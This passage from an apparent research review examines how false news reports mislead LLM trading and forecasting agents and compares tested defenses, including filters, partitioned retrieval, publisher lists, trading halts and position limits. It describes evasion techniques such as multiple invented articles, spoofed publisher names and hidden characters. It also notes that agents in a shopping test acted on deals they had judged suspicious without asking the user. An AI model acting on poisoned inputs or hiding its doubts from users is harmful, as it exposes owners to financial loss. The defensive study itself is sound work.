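The version that changed the fewest decisions left the agent with the lowest return. All three results come from the same two months of bitcoin prices, in which one well-timed or badly timed trade can outweigh several others. Estimating the financial damage would require testing over many separate periods, including rising and falling markets. Average forecast accuracy can also hide harm, as it did when Zhang and Stadie's forecasters adopted the attacker's guesses.

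**Drawdown**, an account's largest fall from a peak, can show risk that the final profit does not. When Wang and Saxena fed their agent false good news about Microsoft every day, the account ended with $503 more than the undisturbed one, but its drawdown was 16.7 percentage points deeper. Drawdown can also make inactivity look good, since an agent that never trades has none, so it is informative only alongside the return and the share of the money invested.

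Changes in an agent's decisions or forecasts are therefore a better main outcome than profit or drawdown for testing whether the agent is deceived. Profit and drawdown show how much the deception could cost, provided the test covers enough different markets.

### Comparing protections fairly

To compare defenses, researchers also need each one's false-positive rate, the share of genuine items that it wrongly blocks or discounts. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) found that most published evaluations omit this figure. Its example is a defense that stops 95% of attacks but would be impractical because it also flags 40% of legitimate behavior.

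Many filters give each item a suspicion score and block items above a threshold. Suppose filter X lowers attack success to 10% but blocks 30% of genuine news, while filter Y lowers it to 20% and blocks 5%. These figures don't show which filter is better. If researchers raise X's threshold until it also blocks only 5% of genuine news, attack success might rise to 35%, and Y would be the better choice at that false-positive rate. Wang and Saxena recommend comparing protections at the same false-positive rate and publishing the whole curve as the threshold changes.

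Wang and Saxena propose measuring false positives on the agent's ordinary news, with nothing added. A protection that made the agent ignore every dramatic report might have a false positive rate close to 0% on that test, yet the agent could still miss a real arrest. The genuine items should therefore be as important and urgent as the false ones. The test also needs enough genuine items for a precise estimate, since a measured rate of 5% from 200 independent items has a 95% interval of roughly 2% to 8%.

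### What a study should report

At a minimum, readers need the following to interpret an attack success rate or compare it with another:

- The model, date, settings and instructions, and what the agent owned and planned to do.
- What the attacker could write or change, how many attempts they had, and what they learned from earlier ones.
- Where the false item appeared, whether it carried a label, and how often the agent found it without help.
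- What counted as success, and who or what decided, with the judge's error rates for each model and attack.
- Results for no item, a neutral item, a false item and a genuine item of the same form.
- The number of separate situations as well as the number of runs, with intervals based on the situations.
- Returns, drawdown and the share of money invested, each compared with an undisturbed account over the same period.
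- For a protection, attack success at a fixed false-positive rate such as 5%, against both the original attacks and attacks adapted to that protection.

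## Which protections have been tested, and what they cost

The most obvious protection is a filter that checks each news item before the agent reads it and blocks the ones that look false. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena argue that such a filter can't work well if it checks one item at a time and has no other information.

### What a filter can learn from one item

A false report that police arrested a chief executive overnight and a true report of an arrest at another company can both be short and urgent and name a source. Nothing in the wording shows which arrest happened, so making the filter stricter will block more true reports as well as more false ones.

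This argument has two premises: the filter has only the text of a single item, and the false item reads like a true one. A protection can escape the first premise by using other information:

- **Provenance**, or where the item came from.
- **Independent sources** that confirm or contradict it.
- **Market state**, such as whether current prices fit the report.

The second premise doesn't always hold. Zhang and Stadie's models could usually pick out the one false passage among five when told that there was exactly one, so the text did contain clues. Lu and Zhang found an even stronger clue, which is that text from a language model tends to be predictable. A filter that measured predictability removed all of their false articles, along with 5% of the real ones. It still removed 92% of the false articles when a different model measured predictability. But when Lu and Zhang made the false articles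 less predictable, the filter caught only 31% of them and they were just as persuasive as before, so the argument applies better to careful attackers than to careless ones.

Even a filter that picks up real clues can be wrong about most of the items it flags, because false reports are rare. Suppose 2% of urgent items are false, and a filter catches 80% of those while also flagging 20% of the genuine ones. Out of 1,000 urgent items:

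- 20 are false, and the filter flags 16 of them.
- 980 are genuine, and the filter flags 196 of them.

Only 16 of the 212 flagged items, or about 7.5%, are false. Catching every false item would raise that share to only about 9%, while cutting false alarms from 20% of genuine items to 1% would raise it to 62%.

The filter improves what gets through, since only four of the 788 unflagged items are false. But if it blocks everything it flags, the agent loses a fifth of its genuine urgent news. A filter this weak is more useful for deciding what to check than what to block. The agent could act at once on the unflagged items and spend time verifying only the other 212.

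### Filtering passages and splitting the archive

Zhang and Stadie tested two protections on forecasting systems. In the first, **passage filtering**, the forecasting model reads each of the five passages its search returned, one at a time, and judges whether it is fabricated. Software removes the passages the model rejects, and the model forecasts from the rest. Microsoft and NVIDIA offer tools that screen retrieved text in a similar way, but for problems such as hidden instructions, not false news.

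The filter removed 99.7% of the false articles. Among stock forecasts that had been contrary to what the attacker wanted, the share that reversed fell from 74% to 23%, close to the rate with no false article.

It also removed 34% of the genuine passages and 47% of the genuine new articles added for comparison. A model can't recognize an event that happened after its training ended, so it can mistake surprising but real news for an invention, and this is the kind of news traders have the most to gain from.

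When there was no attack, the filter changed 27% of decisions. Rerunning the system without the filter changed 18%, so the filter accounts for about nine points. It also made the system less likely to act. Of the forecasts that had been large enough to act on, only 37% stayed that large and kept their direction. Zhang and Stadie found no clear loss of accuracy, but short-term stock movements are so hard to predict that their test could have missed a loss of a few points.

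**Partitioned retrieval** splits the news archive into eight non-overlapping parts. The system searches each part separately, makes one forecast from each search, and reports the median. A false article is in only one part, so it can affect only one of the eight forecasts.

In an invented example, the eight forecasts for a stock are gains of 0.8%, 1.0%, 1.1%, 1.2%, 1.3%, 1.4%, 1.5% and 1.6%. The median is 1.25%. If a false article turns the 1.4% gain into a 5% loss, the median falls only to 1.15%, while the average falls from 1.24% to 0.44%. One article can therefore move the median slightly, although Zhang and Stadie say it can't, and even a small shift could matter when the forecasts are close to zero.

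Partitioned retrieval reduced reversals from 82% to 14%, but this comparison favors it because the unprotected system received the false article in all eight runs. When systems had to find the article themselves, the reversal rate was 22% for an unprotected single search and 14% for partitioned retrieval.

The method changed 21% of decisions when there was no attack, compared with 9% for a rerun. It also weakened the response to a genuine new article by about a third. The method can't distinguish a true story that only one outlet has reported from a false one, since either can reach only one of the eight forecasts.

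### How the two protections failed, separately and together

An attacker can get around either protection by changing the attack slightly. Several articles covering the same invented event from different angles can reach several parts of the archive. With four such articles, reversals under partitioned retrieval rose from 15% to 38%, no better than the 33% for eight forecasts from an undivided archive.

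Passage filtering missed about two thirds of genuine articles in which someone had changed one fact, because nearly everything else in them was true. These altered articles reversed 32% of opposing forecasts, with or without the filter. Invented articles reversed 74% without the filter, so filtering still cuts the success rate of the attacker's best option by more than half.

The researchers then combined the protections by filtering the passages within each of the eight parts. The table shows how often opposing forecasts reversed:

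| False articles in the archive | Partitioned retrieval | Partitioned retrieval and filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 1 invented | 15% | 11% |
| 4 invented, from different angles | 38% | 11% |
| 4 versions of an altered genuine article | 17% | 7% |
| 8 versions | 18% | 14% |
| 16 versions | 26% | 18% |

For comparison, 9% of opposing forecasts reversed when the researchers reran the unprotected system without false articles. The combination therefore stopped both kinds of attack at four articles. It failed at sixteen because reversals had risen by 11 points, above the ten-point limit the researchers had set in advance. The failure was fairly mild, since 18% is still far below the rates for an unprotected system that has read a false article. With only 42 questions, the gap between 18% and 9% could also be chance, although the attack did change measurably more decisions than a rerun.

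The combination had large drawbacks even with no attack. It changed 29% of decisions, compared with 9% for a rerun, and discarded 39% of genuine passages. The share of forecasts too small to act on rose from 62% to 76%.

The lost news is a bigger drawback than the added expense or delay. Each forecast needed 48 model calls instead of one, with 40 to judge passages and eight to forecast. A single-search forecast cost about $0.003 in the study, so 48 calls at that price would cost less than 15 cents. The delay could also be short, because the eight runs don't depend on one another and a system could judge all the passages at the same time.

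Only someone who controls the news archive can use the combination. The AIA Forecaster and the Grok system search the open web, which they can't split into fixed parts, so the filter is the only one of these protections they can use.

### Approved publishers and separate forecasts

Lu and Zhang tested a form of isolation that doesn't require control of the archive. Their forecaster searched as usual, made a separate forecast from each article it kept and another without any article, and reported the median. An agent that searches the web could do the same. They also tested a list of approved publishers and the predictability filter. These are the results for false articles arguing that an event would happen:

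| Protection | Attack | Low forecasts moved above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 article | 56% |
| None | 5 articles | 74% |
| Separate forecasts | 1 article | 18% |
| Separate forecasts | 5 articles | 52% |
| Approved publishers | 5 articles from obscure publishers | 14% |
| Approved publishers | 5 articles under approved names | 77% |
| Predictability filter | 5 articles in less predictable language | 67% |

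About 12% of forecasts crossed 0.5 on a rerun even with no false articles. Against that baseline, separate forecasts stopped most of the effect of a single false article. They helped much less against five false articles, because the system then made only about seven forecasts, most of them from false articles.

Making separate forecasts improved accuracy when there was no attack, lowering the Brier score from 0.250 to 0.222. Better models may not show this improvement, because the small model in the test tended to raise its probability when it read more articles at once, whatever they said, and reading them separately reduced this bias.

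The approved list contained the 2,000 most common of roughly 10,600 publishers in the archive. It blocked articles from obscure websites without making forecasts less accurate on average. That average doesn't show how often a small outlet was first to report an important story, and early reports matter more to a trader than to someone forecasting an event months away.

The list of approved publishers failed when false articles carried a listed publisher's name, because the name in such an archive is only a label that an attacker can copy. To prevent this, software would have to verify that an article came from the publisher's own website or a signed feed. Even then, a list that included press-release services would let in a false release that someone had paid to distribute.

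### A more cautious trading policy

An agent's owner can also require stronger evidence before the agent trades. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, false reports changed 28% of decisions under a conservative policy, 55% under a medium policy and 70% under an aggressive one.

The conservative agent ignored false reports about stocks it planned to hold, but not about those it planned to buy. False reports changed 70% of its decisions on Tesla, one of the planned purchases, compared with 50% of the aggressive agent's. The 28% average would probably have been higher in a test with more planned purchases.

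A cautious policy adds no delay, but we don't know how much true news it makes the agent miss. The researchers tested the agent with false reports but not with true ones of similar importance, so it may have ignored the false reports only because it ignored nearly all news about the stocks it planned to hold.

In the same paper, having one agent combine several analysts' reports reduced attack success to about 9%, but this takes more time. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, by the same researchers, found that the TradingAgents software typically took more than four minutes per decision even in its fastest configuration.

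### Limits and halts outside the model

The protections so far try to keep a false report from changing a decision. Others accept that some decisions will be wrong and limit the damage. Wang and Saxena tested two of these in their simulated market, along with a source check:

- **An automatic halt** freezes the agents' new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall within one minute. It doesn't wait for a model to respond.
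- **Hard limits** cap each agent at 300 shares and stop it from trading once it has lost 3% of the value of a full position.
- **Second-source confirmation** lets an agent act on a headline only if another source reports the same thing.

The table shows the average size of the largest price fall with 400 agents that behave like DeepSeek V4 Flash:

| Controls | False headline | Moderate sale by another trader | Very large sale by another trader |
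|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Automatic halt | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Hard limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Second-source confirmation | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| All three | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

Second-source confirmation was bound to work against the false headline in the simulation, because the headline has no second source and every agent checks correctly. When the check failed for half of the 400 agents, the market crashed in 88% of runs. The halt and hard limits together prevented those crashes too, because they respond to prices and losses regardless of the news.

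In an hour with no shock, the halt unnecessarily stopped trading an average of 0.6 times with 400 DeepSeek agents and 2.4 times with 400 Gemini agents, which often bought after small falls and moved the price themselves. Each halt lasts ten minutes, so 2.4 halts take up about 24 minutes of the hour. Requiring a sharper fall before trading stops reduced the averages to 0.2 and 1.5.

A halt could also trap investors in a stock that is falling for good reason. Wang and Saxena tested this by lowering the stock's true value by 8%. Without controls, the agents pushed the price 9.6% to 11.1% below the new value, and their investors ended 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points behind someone who had held the shares. With the halt and hard limits, the price ended within 0.1% of the new value.

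This result applies to hundreds of agents trading one thinly traded stock. It doesn't show that a halt costs nothing for a single small investor, who might have sold early without affecting the price.

A common protection is a stop-loss, which automatically sells an agent's holding when the agent reaches its loss limit. When the simulated agents used stop-losses set at 3%, the price lost more than half its value in 400 of 450 runs with a shock. Each round of sales pushed other agents past their own limits. Wang and Saxena therefore recommend that the limit stop the agent from trading without selling what it owns, which leaves the owner with the risk of a further fall.

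Exchanges' own safeguards may not be enough. US exchanges pause trading in a large stock when its price moves too far from its average over the previous five minutes. The researchers also simulated this pause, and it never started in 300 runs with the false headline. The agents' orders arrived over four minutes, so the average fell along with the price.

Regulators already require some of these controls for conventional trading programs. Wang and Saxena point out that US brokers with market access must block orders above preset credit or capital limits, and that EU rules require algorithmic traders to be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders.

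### Proposals not yet tested on agents

Researchers have also proposed protections without measuring how well they work on an agent that reads real news. The likely costs follow from how each would operate:

| Proposal | Delay | Effect on true news |
|---|---|---|
| Act only on signed company filings | Until the company files | Misses early reporting and genuine leaks |
| Require agreement between independent feeds | Until a second outlet confirms the story | Misses exclusives while they are still valuable |
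| Take smaller positions on weaker evidence | The time needed to assess the evidence | Reduces the profit from early true reports |
| Ask a person to approve the trade | Until the person responds | Misses opportunities that pass in the meantime |

**Signed filings** show who sent a document but not whether it is true. Zhang and Stadie cite a false offer to buy the cosmetics company Avon, submitted in May 2015 through EDGAR, the official US system for company filings. Avon's shares rose 20%. Checking only the source's name offers even less protection. Wang and Saxena replayed four real hoaxes that had spread through a hacked news account, fake verified accounts and a press-release service, and concluded that such a check would probably have passed all four.

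**Independent feeds** protect an agent only if they don't take their reports from one another. Reuters, for example, took the false tariff report of April 2025 from CNBC. Zhang and Stadie suggest counting nearly identical articles as one source, which would also make it harder to mislead a system with many copies. They note that nobody has measured how much genuine news this would discard. None of the 15 trading designs that Wang and Saxena reviewed checks both where a report came from and whether another source confirms it.

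A crypto agent can use the ledger as an independent source to check whether a company moved its tokens, but not whether it signed a partnership. The ledger would also confirm wash trades, since those did take place. Time-weighted prices filter out brief false spikes but are slow to reflect real changes. Eswaran and colleagues told crypto agents to prefer data services to search results, but didn't test that instruction separately.

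**Position limits can also depend on the evidence**, rather than being fixed as in the simulation. Wang and Saxena describe software that gives each report a trust score between 0 and 1 and limits the resulting trade in proportion to that score, but they publish no results for it.

Suppose an agent can spend $20,000 and a report would normally lead it to buy $16,000 of a stock. If the report has a trust score of 0.1, the agent may spend only a tenth of its budget, or $2,000. If the report is false and the stock falls 3%, the agent loses $60 instead of $480. If the report is true and the stock rises 2%, the agent gains $40 instead of $320. The limit cuts both the loss and the gain to one eighth, so it improves the balance between them only if false reports tend to get lower scores than true ones. Even if the scores are uninformative, the limit would reduce the harm from any single report.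 It would have to apply to the agent's total holding of the stock, because otherwise eight reports with scores of 0.1 could lead the agent to buy the full $16,000.

**Human approval** gives a person a chance to notice a suspicious report, but the person may not see what the model read. Rizvani and colleagues altered headlines with look-alike letters and hidden text, so someone checking the original web page would have found nothing unusual. An approval screen would need to show the exact text the model received and mark any hidden or substituted characters. People also believe plain falsehoods, as the journalists who repeated the tariff report did.

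Agents can't be relied on to ask for approval when they should. In the shopping test with fake bargains, no model asked the user about a deal it had called suspicious. Ordinary software could instead require approval for every order above a certain size. Small trades would stay fast, but an attacker could try to trigger many small trades instead of one large one.
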